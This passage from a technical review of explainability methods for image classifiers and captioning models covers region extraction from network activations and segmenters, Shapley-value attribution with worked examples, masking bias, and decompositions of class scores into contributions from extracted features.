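| XRAI | 18.1 → 32.9 | 6.0 → 11.3 | 5.5 → 11.3 |

Some of the gains are large, such as 21.1 points for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18 and 26.8 points for RISE on VGG16. The paper claims a consistent improvement for all saliency methods and networks, but LRP on VGG16 lost 8.2 points. Plain LRP on VGG16 has the highest score in the table, so using the regions worsened the highest-scoring map.

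The benefit is also limited to the strictest criterion. Four of the 15 combinations got worse at 50% overlap, and nine did at 30%. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that a smooth heat map helps with rough localization and that averaging within regions removes this smoothness.

NAS fares better against SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. At 70% overlap, NAS beat SLIC in all 15 combinations, and SLIC superpixels never improved a saliency method by more than 1.1 points. Activations seem to provide information about a bird's extent that colour alone doesn't.

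None of this shows that the network used the bird. If a network recognised gulls by the sea behind them, a faithful explanation would highlight the sea and do badly on the localization test. The researchers present localization only as an indirect test of whether the regions capture relevant content. Their more direct test, which deletes regions, also has problems.

### Transformers and object detectors

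Many models that combine vision and language have a backbone other than a CNN, such as a vision transformer. The transformer divides the image into square patches and computes one vector for each, plus one extra vector that belongs to no patch. Cafagna and colleagues stack these vectors into a matrix, factorize it and use the result to select groups of related patches, each of which becomes a region.

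To remove negative values before factorizing, Cafagna and colleagues rescale all values to between 0 and 1, whereas Gildenblat and Hadar replace negative values with zero. Rescaling keeps the differences between negative values but moves the zero point. If the values range from −2 to 2, a channel with a value of 0 ends up at 0.5, and the factors have to account for activity that wasn't in the original values.

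Cafagna and colleagues find the transformer's regions less detailed than those from a CNN, and attribute this to dividing the image into patches. A grid of 16-pixel patches is finer than that of VGG-16's final layer, but a region made of whole patches has a stepped border, which interpolation would smooth out. When Boubekki and colleagues applied NAS to a vision transformer, it produced many small artifacts, most visibly in a photograph of a ship.

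Transformer activations can still give useful regions. In *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*, a follow-up to NAS, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) used a transformer trained without labels to divide each image into five groups. On PASCAL VOC 2007, at least one region had over 50% overlap with an object's box in 62.7% of images, compared with 43.1% for SLIC. But they used the true boxes to pick the best region in each image, so an analyst without boxes should expect worse results.

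Faster R-CNN, an object detector often used as a backbone, is a harder case. It produces one vector for each box around a likely object, and these boxes overlap heavily. In an example from Cafagna and colleagues, factorization sensibly grouped the boxes for "collar", "man", "neck" and "sleeve", but together they covered a large part of the picture, and other features covered much of the same area. Hiding one region would then hide most of another, so the test could hardly separate their effects. The researchers conclude that factorization can be adapted to this backbone but doesn't produce regions fine enough for an informative explanation.

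### Regions from an outside segmenter

For such backbones, Cafagna and colleagues use a separate segmentation model, STEGO, which learned to divide images into meaningful regions without training on hand-drawn outlines. For the caption "riding a dirt bike", its six regions gave a more fine-grained explanation than the regions from a CNN, a transformer or a grid. STEGO works with any backbone because its only input is the photograph. But the analyst can't choose the number of regions, which was usually below ten, and the regions no longer reflect what the captioning model has learned to group together.

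The attributions are still about the captioning model. If hiding the area inside STEGO's outline of the bike changes the caption, the captioning model depended on those pixels, regardless of how the outline was drawn. But the segmenter determines which regions the analyst can test. It may join things that the captioning model distinguishes, or separate things that the captioning model treats alike. Boubekki and colleagues show a mild case in which Segment Anything, a widely used segmentation model, put an owl's two eyes in different segments.

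One compromise is to take the borders of regions from a segmenter and group the regions using the network being explained. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* because they find that enlarged heat maps give ambiguous, block-like regions. They divide images with Segment Anything, keeping its finest division into segments that cover at least 1% of the image. They then run each segment through the CNN and cluster the segments by their activations.

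Grobrügge and colleagues avoid the grey background that ACE puts around its segments by passing the mask through the network with the image. After each masked layer, they discard values that depend only on hidden pixels. The remaining activations represent the segment largely without its surroundings, which avoids much of the uncertainty caused by large receptive fields.

They start masking only after the first convolutional layer, so some context still gets in. In ResNet50, that layer's 7 × 7 windows include a narrow band around the segment, which helps preserve the shape of a small part such as a tyre. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, they shrink the mask by the width of the window, because a background segment could otherwise reveal the outline of the object missing from it. They admit that this strategy is imperfect.

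Isolating the segments also changes what the CNN computes. In the original prediction, the CNN processed the tyre with the rest of the car, and its activations for the tyre may differ when the tyre appears alone.

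## Removing regions and sharing out the effect with Shapley values

The effect of hiding a region depends on what else is visible. If either a glass or a raised chin is enough for the network to answer "drinking", hiding one doesn't change the answer while the other is visible. Shapley values account for this by averaging a region's effect over all combinations of the other regions. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members.

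### A game with three regions

In game theory terms, each region is a player, and any set S of regions is a coalition. The coalition's value v(S) is the model's output, such as a class score, when the regions in S are visible and the rest are hidden. The regions can be grid squares, superpixels, detected objects or semantic masks (*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, 2026), and the calculation is the same for all of them.

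Suppose a photograph has three regions, a glass (G), a face (F) and the background (B), and the model's output for "drinking" is as follows.

| Visible regions | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| G | 0.5 |
| F | 0.2 |
| B | 0 |
| G and F | 0.9 |
| G and B | 0.5 |
| F and B | 0.3 |
| All | 1.0 |

An analyst can start with the whole image hidden, reveal the regions one at a time, and record how much each one adds to the network's output. The glass adds 0.5 if it is revealed first, but 0.7 if the face is already visible. The three regions can be revealed in six different orders.

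| Order | G adds | F adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, F, B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| G, B, F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F, G, B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| F, B, G | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, G, F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, F, G | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The averages are the Shapley values. For M regions, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

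where the sum runs over all coalitions S without region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Simpler measures don't divide up the total correctly. Hiding one region at a time gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3, and showing one region at a time gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.7. The sums differ because the regions interact. The glass and the face are worth 0.2 more together than separately, and the face and the background 0.1 more. Hiding regions one at a time counts each of these extra amounts twice, and showing them one at a time leaves them out. Shapley values split each extra amount equally between the two regions.

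Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, list the four rules that only Shapley values satisfy together:

- The attributions add up to the value of the full image minus the value of the fully hidden one.
- Two regions that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- A region that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the output is the sum of two models' outputs, each region's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two models.

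According to the first rule, Shapley values explain the difference between the model's values for the full image and for the image with everything hidden. If the model gave "drinking" a value of 1.0 for the full image and 0.3 with everything hidden, the attributions would add up to 0.7.

### Kernel SHAP

Most software finds these values by regression. The method, called Kernel SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It approximates the value of each coalition by a constant φ₀ plus one number φᵢ for every visible region, and chooses these numbers to minimise

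Σ π(S) · [ v(S) − φ₀ − (sum of φᵢ over the regions in S) ]².

The weight of a coalition with s visible regions is

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the fully hidden and the full image, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. The regression therefore has to match these two values exactly, which makes the attributions add up to the difference between them. A program can build this in as a constraint or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, replace infinity with a large constant such as a million.

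With three regions, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the same as the averages above. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all coalitions always gives the exact Shapley values. These values can still be unreliable for predicting the output for a partly hidden image. With only the glass and background visible, the additive approximation gives 0.65, but the model's output is 0.5.

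With more regions, the weights become very unequal. For 11 regions, a coalition with one visible region has a weight of 1/11, and one with five has a weight of 1/1,386. The 22 coalitions with exactly one region visible or exactly one hidden are about 1% of all coalitions but have 38% of the finite weight. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) points out that most coalitions therefore have little effect on the result, which suggests a way to save computation.

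### Testing only some of the coalitions

Each coalition needs its own run of the model, and M regions form 2ᴹ coalitions. The 2,048 coalitions of 11 regions are manageable, but 256 superpixels form 2²⁵⁶ coalitions, a 78-digit number, so an exact calculation is impossible. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides photographs into 247 superpixels, which would also make an exact calculation impossible.

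Kernel SHAP usually draws coalitions at random and is more likely to draw those with high weights. Every masked image helps to estimate all the attributions at once, so Lundberg and Lee needed fewer model runs than with separate samples for each region. However, random draws add error. Coalitions of the same size should count equally, but *shapr* (2025) notes that some can get more weight because they happen to be drawn more often. It describes a correction that replaces the number of draws with weights calculated from the kernel.

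Cafagna and colleagues sort the coalitions by weight and test as many as the budget allows, starting with the heaviest, so the selection involves no randomness. To compare this with random sampling, they ran the full calculation as a reference and measured the mean squared error of both methods over ten runs. Their method's error was orders of magnitude smaller at every sample size they tried.

These sample sizes were a half, a quarter and an eighth of all coalitions, so the comparison doesn't cover images divided into many regions. With 256 squares and a budget of 2,048, sorting by weight covers all 512 coalitions with one square visible or one hidden, but only about 2% of the 65,280 with two visible or two hidden. It never tests an image with half the squares visible. This helps explain why Cafagna and colleagues found their explanations with many squares unreliable. For the 11 regions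 from extracted features, the same budget covers every coalition, so sampling adds no error.

Sorting coalitions by weight is also convenient because it gives the same result every time. But if the budget runs out partway through a group of coalitions with equal weight, the program leaves some out based only on the order in which it generates them. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the resulting error, whereas the results from repeated random samples would vary.

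### Explaining a whole caption

A Shapley calculation needs a numerical value for each coalition, but a caption is text. A common solution is to explain the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the score the model gives to each token. Cafagna and colleagues object that this requires a separate Shapley calculation for every token. With ten tokens and 11 regions, that would mean 20,480 coalition values and ten explanations, none of which covers the meaning of the whole sentence.

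They use a single game for the whole caption instead:

1. Generate a caption for the original image and convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Hide some regions, generate a new caption and convert that into an embedding too.
3. Use the similarity of the two embeddings as the value of the coalition.

The similarity of the original embedding e and the new one e′ is

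cos(e, e′) = e·e′ / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Cafagna and colleagues call this the "cosine distance", although their formula is cosine similarity, and the journal version by Cafagna and colleagues keeps the same wording. The difference matters because distance is normally 1 − cos(e, e′), and using it would reverse the sign of every attribution. In the three-region example, the glass would get −0.60. Their figures show the glass as a positive contribution to "drinking", which fits similarity.

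The full image always has a value of 1 if the model gives it the same caption each time. The attributions therefore add up to 1 minus the similarity between the original caption and the caption for the fully hidden image. This total can vary between images, so an attribution of 0.2 may be a much larger share of the total in one image than in another.

These experiments used OFA, a model that has a CNN as part of its backbone and was trained on 20 million pairs of images and texts. OFA can write captions and answer questions about a photograph, so Cafagna and colleagues could compare explanations for different questions about the same image. They expected a question about where someone is to involve a broad area, and a question about what the person is doing to involve something more specific. In the examples they show, the regions from extracted features fit this pattern, and the squares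 give coarser results.

Using a single number for a whole caption also loses information. Suppose hiding the glass changes "a man drinking wine" to "a man eating", and hiding the shirt changes it to "a woman drinking wine". If both captions are equally similar to the original, the attributions can't show that one region affected the action and the other the person. The embedding also comes from another model, so the explanation depends partly on which differences in meaning that model represents.

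The method can also miss small effects. If hiding a region lowers OFA's confidence but doesn't change its words, the similarity stays at 1, whereas token scores would change. The problem is probably worst for one-word answers such as "drinking", which either stay the same or change completely.

Finally, Cafagna and colleagues multiply each region's Shapley value by the heat map of its feature, so that areas where the feature is stronger get a deeper colour. The Shapley value measures the effect of the region as a whole. Differences in colour within a region show only where the feature is strong, because the method never hides parts of the region separately.

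### When regions overlap

The masks from extracted features can overlap, and a pixel in two masks is visible if either region is. In Cafagna and colleagues' view, this departs from the assumption behind Shapley values that the players are independent. In the journal version, they take independence to mean that no two features correlate or overlap.

Lundberg and Lee assume independence only to simplify how the hidden part is filled in. Ideally, the value of a coalition would be the model's average output over everything the hidden part could plausibly contain, given the visible part. If the parts are independent, one can fill in the hidden part without considering the visible one. If the model is also linear, filling it in once with average values is enough. The Shapley formula works for any table of coalition values, even if the regions overlap, but overlap changes how the credit is divided.

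In an extreme case, one region covers a wheel and another covers the whole car. Suppose the output is 1 if the wheel is visible and 0 otherwise. Revealing either region reveals the wheel, so whichever is revealed first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each region therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although most of the car has no effect on the output.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) builds its regions from connected light and dark shapes, which nest in this way. To draw a map, the method gives each pixel the sum of the attributions of all the shapes that contain it. In the example, the wheel would get 1.0 and the rest of the car 0.5, so the wheel would stand out but the rest of the car would still get undeserved credit.

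Extracted features overlap much less. In 1,000 images, Cafagna and colleagues found that the overlap covered 0.77% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.63. They add in the journal version that this holds at least for the model they used. Faster R-CNN's boxes overlap heavily, so it doesn't hold for every backbone.

They also tried removing the overlap by assigning the shared pixels at random to one of the two regions. Most explanations stayed similar, but some changed unpredictably. In one example, which they call cherry-picked, separating the regions visibly changed the explanation of "drinking" even though the overlap was small.

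Cafagna and colleagues conclude that forcing the regions apart damages their meaning and leads to misleading explanations. Their example shows that moving a few pixels can change the explanation, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is misleading, because nobody knows the correct attributions. A thin strip along the edge of a glass may contain much of the evidence for the glass, or the changed outline may affect OFA's answer.

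### Does size matter?

Unlike the squares in a grid, extracted features vary in area, so a large region might get a large attribution just because hiding it removes more of the image. To test this, Cafagna and colleagues divided each region's Shapley value by the share of the image it covers, and compared the ranking of the regions before and after.

They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for completely different ones. Across 100 explanations, the lowest score was 0.9. They concluded that size doesn't significantly affect the attributions.

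The result shows that correcting for size would barely change which regions rank highest, but it can't rule out an effect of size. Suppose three regions cover 10%, 20% and 40% of an image and have attributions of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16. These attributions depend entirely on size, yet dividing them by size gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking would also stay the same if the regions had similar sizes. Comparing the sizes with the attributions directly would have been a better test.

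### What a network makes of a masked image

The coalition values are computed from images with parts missing, which are unlike the photographs used in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on how these values are defined. If the model responds to the hole as well as to the missing content, even exact Shapley values will not measure the effect of the content alone.

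This distortion is known as missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, illustrate it with a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as showing a tumour. When they covered irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". In a Shapley calculation, the irrelevant parts would get credit for the tumour prediction because revealing them restores it.

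CNNs have particular difficulty with missing regions because their convolutions slide over the whole grid, so any removed region has to be filled with something. A transformer can leave out the hidden patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several masked photographs that transformers still classify correctly when they skip the hidden patches, while ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong classes. Sridhar and colleagues filled the patches with black instead of skipping them, so their transformer could have the same bias.

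Researchers have filled the removed regions in quite different ways. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses a fixed baseline, MorphoSHAP uses mid-grey, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* uses the average of 50 randomly selected images. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier findings that small changes in how parts are hidden can produce very different explanations. More realistic fillings from a generative model may help, but they can introduce new content.

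Another remedy is to correct the output. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged but multiply its class scores by a matrix and add a constant vector, choosing both so that the predictions for masked images match those for the complete images. On brain scans, this improved the rankings from Kernel SHAP and a related method, judged by whether the top-ranked parts alone preserved the model's confidence. However, the attributions describe the network together with its correction. The method also needs class scores, so it wouldn't work directly for captions compared by their embeddings.

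Removing a region that closely follows an object's outline creates another problem, because the shape of the hole may reveal what is missing. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses objects outlined by a segmentation model as the players, and the value of a coalition is again the similarity between text embeddings. Goldshmidt compared three ways of hiding an object: covering its exact outline, covering the rectangular box around it, and covering the box but leaving other objects inside it visible.

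To test them, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write questions about photographs and name the object needed to answer each one. The table shows how often, in percent, the named object had the highest attribution.

| Model | Exact outline | Box | Box, other objects visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

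Always choosing the most central object would have been right 37.5% of the time. The third method scored highest for every model, although its lead for LLaVA was tiny. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's choice of object, and a model may not have relied on that object for its answer. But they show that the way of hiding an object can change which one ranks highest.

Masks from a coarse CNN grid probably reveal less about the object than an exact outline would, because they are blurry and often miss parts of it. But the parts they leave uncovered can also reveal the object. For example, OFA may still recognise a glass if its rim stays visible.

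### How the choice of regions changes the result

The example of the glass and face also shows how much the Shapley values depend on how the photograph is divided into regions. Suppose a grid line cuts the glass into two halves, and either half is enough for the model to recognise it. Each half then gets 0.28 and the face gets 0.38, so the face becomes the most important region even though the model and the photograph are the same.

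Cafagna and colleagues found something similar when they asked OFA where a photograph was taken and it answered "on a dirty road". With regions from extracted features, the background had a positive attribution, while the person and animals had negative ones. With squares, some of these attributions had the opposite sign. They checked 40 pairs of explanations by hand, and about 10% diverged to some extent. This weakens one of their arguments for allowing overlap, which is that the results agree with those from squares.

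The Owen value reduces the effect of cutting up an object by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group come directly after one another. If the two halves of the glass form a group, they get 0.30 each, 0.60 in total, and the face's share returns to 0.35. Grouping also leaves fewer coalitions to test. Zhou and colleagues build a hierarchy of groups, from large regions down to pixels, and calculate that the amount of computation then grows roughly with the square or cube of the number of pixels instead of exponentially.

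They also argue that ordinary Shapley values treat pixels unfairly, because a pixel would get zero if its neighbours could replace it. But a pixel gets zero only if it adds nothing to any coalition, including those without its neighbours. If this were true of every pixel in a region, revealing them one by one would never change the output, so the region would have no effect either. In the example, each half of the glass still gets 0.28, even though it is unnecessary when the other half is visible. The better reason to use groups is that the credit for an object then doesn't depend on how finely it is divided. The groups still have to be chosen, and Zhou and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on them.

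For images with distracting context, *Seeing Through Distractions* proposes dividing the credit with the least core, another idea from game theory, instead of Shapley values. The least core divides the total so that the coalition worst off relative to its own value does as well as possible. In the three-region example, this gives the background 0.05 and the glass anything from 0.55 to 0.65, with the rest going to the face. The Shapley values lie in the middle of this range. The least core can therefore allow many divisions where Shapley values give only one.

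Recent work has also looked outside the network for better regions. Goldshmidt describes PixelSHAP as the first method to combine segmented objects with Shapley values for models that generate text, although Cafagna and colleagues had already done this for captions in 2023, using regions from STEGO. MorphoSHAP labels its shapes by size and geometry, so an explanation can credit a large elongated structure or a small circle. Because these labels mean the same thing in every image, the results can be added up for a whole class.

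Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. They revealed each image's pixels from most to least important and averaged the probability of the predicted class as they did so. On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876, compared with 0.736 for Kernel SHAP with SLIC superpixels. The gap was wider on satellite images, at 0.885 against 0.616, but the two methods were practically equal on a set of bird photographs. The test also relies on partly hidden images, so a method may score well partly because hiding its regions disrupts the network less.

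The shapes come from differences in brightness, and Prabhakaran and colleagues expect them to work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture. Features from a CNN's activations can represent texture, but the comparison didn't include any method that uses these features as regions.

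## Breaking a class score into contributions from extracted features

If a photograph shows a paw on a lawn, hiding that region removes the fur and the grass together. An analyst can measure their contributions separately by leaving the photograph unchanged and tracing each extracted feature through the output part of the network to the class score. For networks like ResNet-50, this takes only multiplication and addition.

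### The sum behind ICE

ResNet-50 computes a class score by applying one class weight per channel to the averaged activation vector and adding a constant, the bias. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, build their method, ICE, on this structure. They apply NMF to the activations of the last convolutional layer for images of one class. Every activation vector is then a sum of factors plus a residual, which is whatever the factors fail to reproduce. One can average and weight these parts separately, so the class score is

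score = h̄₁(W₁·v) + h̄₂(W₂·v) + … + h̄ₖ(Wₖ·v) + ū·v + b.

Here h̄ᵢ is the mean strength of factor Wᵢ over all positions, v is the list of class weights, ū is the average residual and b is the bias. The product Wᵢ·v is the factor's class weight, which is the same for every image.

If the class weights in the earlier example of four fur and grass patches are (1,−1,2) and there is no bias, the fur factor (2,1,0) has a class weight of 2 − 1 = 1, and the grass factor (0,1,3) has a class weight of −1 + 6 = 5.

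| | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 1 | 0.5 |
| Class weight | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution | 1 | 2.5 |

The total is 3.5, the same score the network computes from the averaged activation vector (2,1.5,1.5). Fur is twice as strong as grass on average, but grass contributes more because its class weight is larger. A factor's contribution at each position is its heat map value there times its class weight, divided by the number of positions. The bottom-right patch contains both features, with fur contributing 0.25 and grass 1.25.

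Contributions can be negative, even though the factors and amounts can't, because class weights can have either sign.

Zhang and colleagues explain the class score before the softmax, the step that turns all the class scores into probabilities. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the contributions to a single score are partly arbitrary. Suppose every class's weight on the first channel were higher by 1. All scores would rise by 2, the mean of that channel, and no probability would change. But fur's contribution would rise from 1 to 3, overtaking that of grass. Dividing up the difference between two class scores avoids this problem and answers the clearer question of why the network preferred one class to the other.

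### Exact fit, different contributions

Without the bottom left patch, the only one with pure grass, NMF has several exact solutions. They all give a score of 3 but divide it differently among the features.

| Second factor | Contribution of fur | Contribution of the second factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,3), grass | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3 |
| (1,1.5,3), in between | 1.17 | 1.83 | 3 |
| (2,2,3), fur and grass | 1 | 2 | 3 |

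All three solutions have perfect fidelity because none leaves a residual, so fidelity alone doesn't determine how to divide the score. The choice of solution can even change which feature contributes more. If the third class weight were 4/3 instead of 2, fur would contribute 1.33 and grass 1 with the first solution, but fur would contribute 1 and the mixed factor 1.33 with the last.

### How much of the prediction the features keep

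Real photographs leave a residual, and Zhang and colleagues measured its effect. They replaced the last activations of two ResNet-50s with reconstructions from the extracted features. One network classified ImageNet photographs, and the other classified the 200 bird species of CUB. For each class, they extracted between 5 and 50 features with PCA, NMF or clustering. They measured how often the predicted class stayed the same and how large the errors in the class scores were relative to the scores.

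PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close, though it fell further behind as the number of features grew, and clustering did worst.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) reports the same order of methods when comparing activations instead of predictions. For ten ImageNet classes on ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. These errors are large even though the features keep most of the information needed for the prediction.

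PCA can fit better without explaining the prediction better. It subtracts the mean activation vector, so the mean gets its own term in the sum. In the fur and grass example, the four patches' scores on each component add up to zero, so both components contribute nothing and the mean contributes the entire 3.5. When an analyst fits PCA to a whole class, the components' contributions describe how an image differs from the class average. If every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head can end up in the average and disappear from the explanation. Fel and colleagues raise a similar objection and also found PCA the least stable method. They extracted features from different subsets of the images and measured how much the features changed. For ResNet-50, the change was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

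Zhang and colleagues also suggest discarding the network's final layers and classifying with the approximate model where an accurate explanation matters most. The explanation is then exact by construction, but accuracy falls by 2–5% with 30 or more features from NMF or PCA. Their test considered only the top five classes as candidates, which is easier than choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

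### When the output part is not linear

In VGG-16, the class scores are a non-linear function of the last convolutional layer's output, because several layers with ReLU lie between them. The same is true in any network if the analyst extracts features from an early enough layer. A feature then has no fixed weight for a class, because its effect on the score depends on which other features are present.

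One substitute is the directional derivative. ICE uses it for earlier layers, by moving an activation vector a slightly in the direction of a factor and recording how fast the class score g changes:

[g(a + εWᵢ) − g(a − εWᵢ)] / 2ε, for a very small ε.

Zhang and colleagues average this over all positions and images. ACE ranks its clusters with a related test called TCAV. As *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, a concept counts as an influence on the class if the derivative is positive. The test uses only the derivative's sign, so in the fur and grass example both features pass for every image, even though the class weight of grass is five times that of fur.

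A derivative also doesn't depend directly on how much of the feature an image contains. If the output part is linear, the derivative for grass is 5 even in a photograph without grass. The derivative may help predict how a little more grass would change the score, but it doesn't measure how much grass contributed to the score the network gave.

CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. The analyst multiplies the strength of every feature by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs the output part, and repeats this many times. The index of feature i is

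Sᵢ = E[ Var(output | all multipliers except mᵢ) ] / Var(output).

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only feature i's multiplier can vary. Because this includes the feature's interactions with other features, the indices can sum to more than 1. If the output part is linear, there are no interactions, and each index is the feature's squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. Fur then has an index of 1/7.25 = 0.14 and grass 0.86, although they contribute 29% and 71% of the score. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature that lowers the score by 2.5 gets the same index as one that raises it by 2.5.

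Shapley values work here as they do for image regions, except that the players are features. To hide a feature, the analyst sets its strength to zero and reruns only the output part. If there are many features, the analyst still has to sample the coalitions.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose either of two features is enough for full confidence, so the output is min(1, f + g), where f and g are the features' strengths. (A network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − f − g).) If both strengths are 1, the output is 1 and the measures give the following values.

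| Measure | Each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative × strength | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one feature | 0 | 0 |
| Add one feature to an empty image | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zero | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sobol index (share of variance) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

All of these values are correct, but they measure different things. Removing either feature changes nothing because the other is enough on its own. But a reader who sees only "0" next to both features would conclude that the network ignored them. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are safer choices when the explanation has to account for the whole output.

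Setting features to zero avoids the holes that masking leaves in a photograph, but it can still produce activations that no photograph would. A non-linear output part may respond to them unpredictably. This doesn't matter if the output part is linear, because each feature then has the same effect whatever else is present.

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) replaces the sum with a decision tree, which uses ICE's features to reach a prediction through a series of if-then rules. Mutahar and Miller argue that weights are sometimes hard to interpret and that a tree can show how features interact. However, the tree is a separate model that imitates the CNN. At the last layer of ResNet-50, where the class score is linear, the tree has to approximate a simple sum by a series of steps.

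### When the measures agree

Fel and colleagues put these methods into one scheme, which extracts features by finding a dictionary that reconstructs the activations, then estimates their importance by applying an ordinary attribution method to the features' strengths instead of to pixels. They used this scheme to adapt seven more saliency-map methods and derived what each one gives when the output part is linear. The values for fur and grass are as follows.

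| Method | What it gives with a linear output part | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative; SmoothGrad | Class weight of the feature | 1 | 5 |
| Derivative × strength; Integrated Gradients; removing one feature | Contribution | 1 | 2.5 |
| RISE | Bias + half of (total + contribution) | 2.25 | 3 |
| VarGrad | Zero for every feature | 0 | 0 |

SmoothGrad averages the derivative over slightly noisy strengths, and VarGrad takes its variance, which is zero because the derivative is constant. RISE multiplies the strengths by random numbers and averages the outputs for which the feature being scored is at full strength. Shapley values also equal the contributions here, because no feature's effect depends on the others. The paper's derivation halves the value for Integrated Gradients, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect the ranking.

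Fel and colleagues prove that derivative × strength, Integrated Gradients, removal and RISE all give the best possible results on three tests in this setting. One test removes features in order of importance and another adds them in that order, and both track the class score. The third removes random sets of features and correlates the change in score with their summed importance. Removal does best because taking out a feature lowers the score by exactly its contribution, so starting with the largest contributions lowers the score as fast as possible.

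The plain derivative has no such guarantee. It would rank a feature with a class weight of 10 and a mean strength of 0.01 first, even though that feature contributes only 0.1 to the class score. Sobol indices can also fail because they ignore whether a feature raises or lowers the score, so the test might begin by removing a feature that was lowering it.

The theorem's "best possible" claim applies only to the ranking of features already extracted, and the tests start from the reconstructed activations. Every exact factorization of the three patches gets a perfect result, including some that rank fur above grass and others that rank grass above fur.

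Fel and colleagues also ran the tests on a ResNet-50 at four depths, using eight importance measures. On average, the importance estimates became more faithful towards the end of the network, and the features also scored better there. This supports the usual choice of the last layer, although its heat maps are coarse.

Importance scores for single images can show how a network recognises a class. Fel and colleagues recorded which feature mattered most in each image that ResNet-50 might call a lemon. In 90% of the samples, it was the texture of the peel. When the most important feature was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. They also traced some mistakes, which an average over the class would hide, to single features. The network called an orange a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape.

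### Two meanings of completeness

Researchers use "completeness" for two properties. A set of features is complete if it keeps enough information to recover the network's predictions. A set of contributions is complete if the contributions add up to the score. Contributions computed from a complete set of features can still be incomplete. In the table for min(1, f + g), removing each feature in turn gives contributions that sum to 0, although the output is 1.

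In 2020, Yeh and colleagues introduced a completeness score for the information in the features. They trained a decoder to turn the feature strengths back into activations, passed these to the part of the original network that produces the output, and measured classification accuracy on a normalised scale (described in Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*). Their method ConceptSHAP then used Shapley values to divide the score among the features. These values show how much each feature helps with classification over a whole dataset, so they don't explain why the network classified a particular photograph as it did.

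Yeh's score compares predictions made from the features with the true labels, so a high score doesn't guarantee that those predictions match the network's. If the network and the features each classify 80% of the images correctly but make mistakes on different images, they agree on only 60%.

### Features with more than one direction

ICE's contributions add up to the original score only if one includes the residual. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, treat what is left over as a feature of its own. They also allow a feature to be a subspace, which consists of all combinations of several directions. A feature for windows, for example, could then cover activation vectors that differ from one kind of window to another. The method has four steps:

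1. Write each activation vector as a combination of as few other activation vectors as possible.
2. Group the vectors according to which ones appear in each other's combinations.
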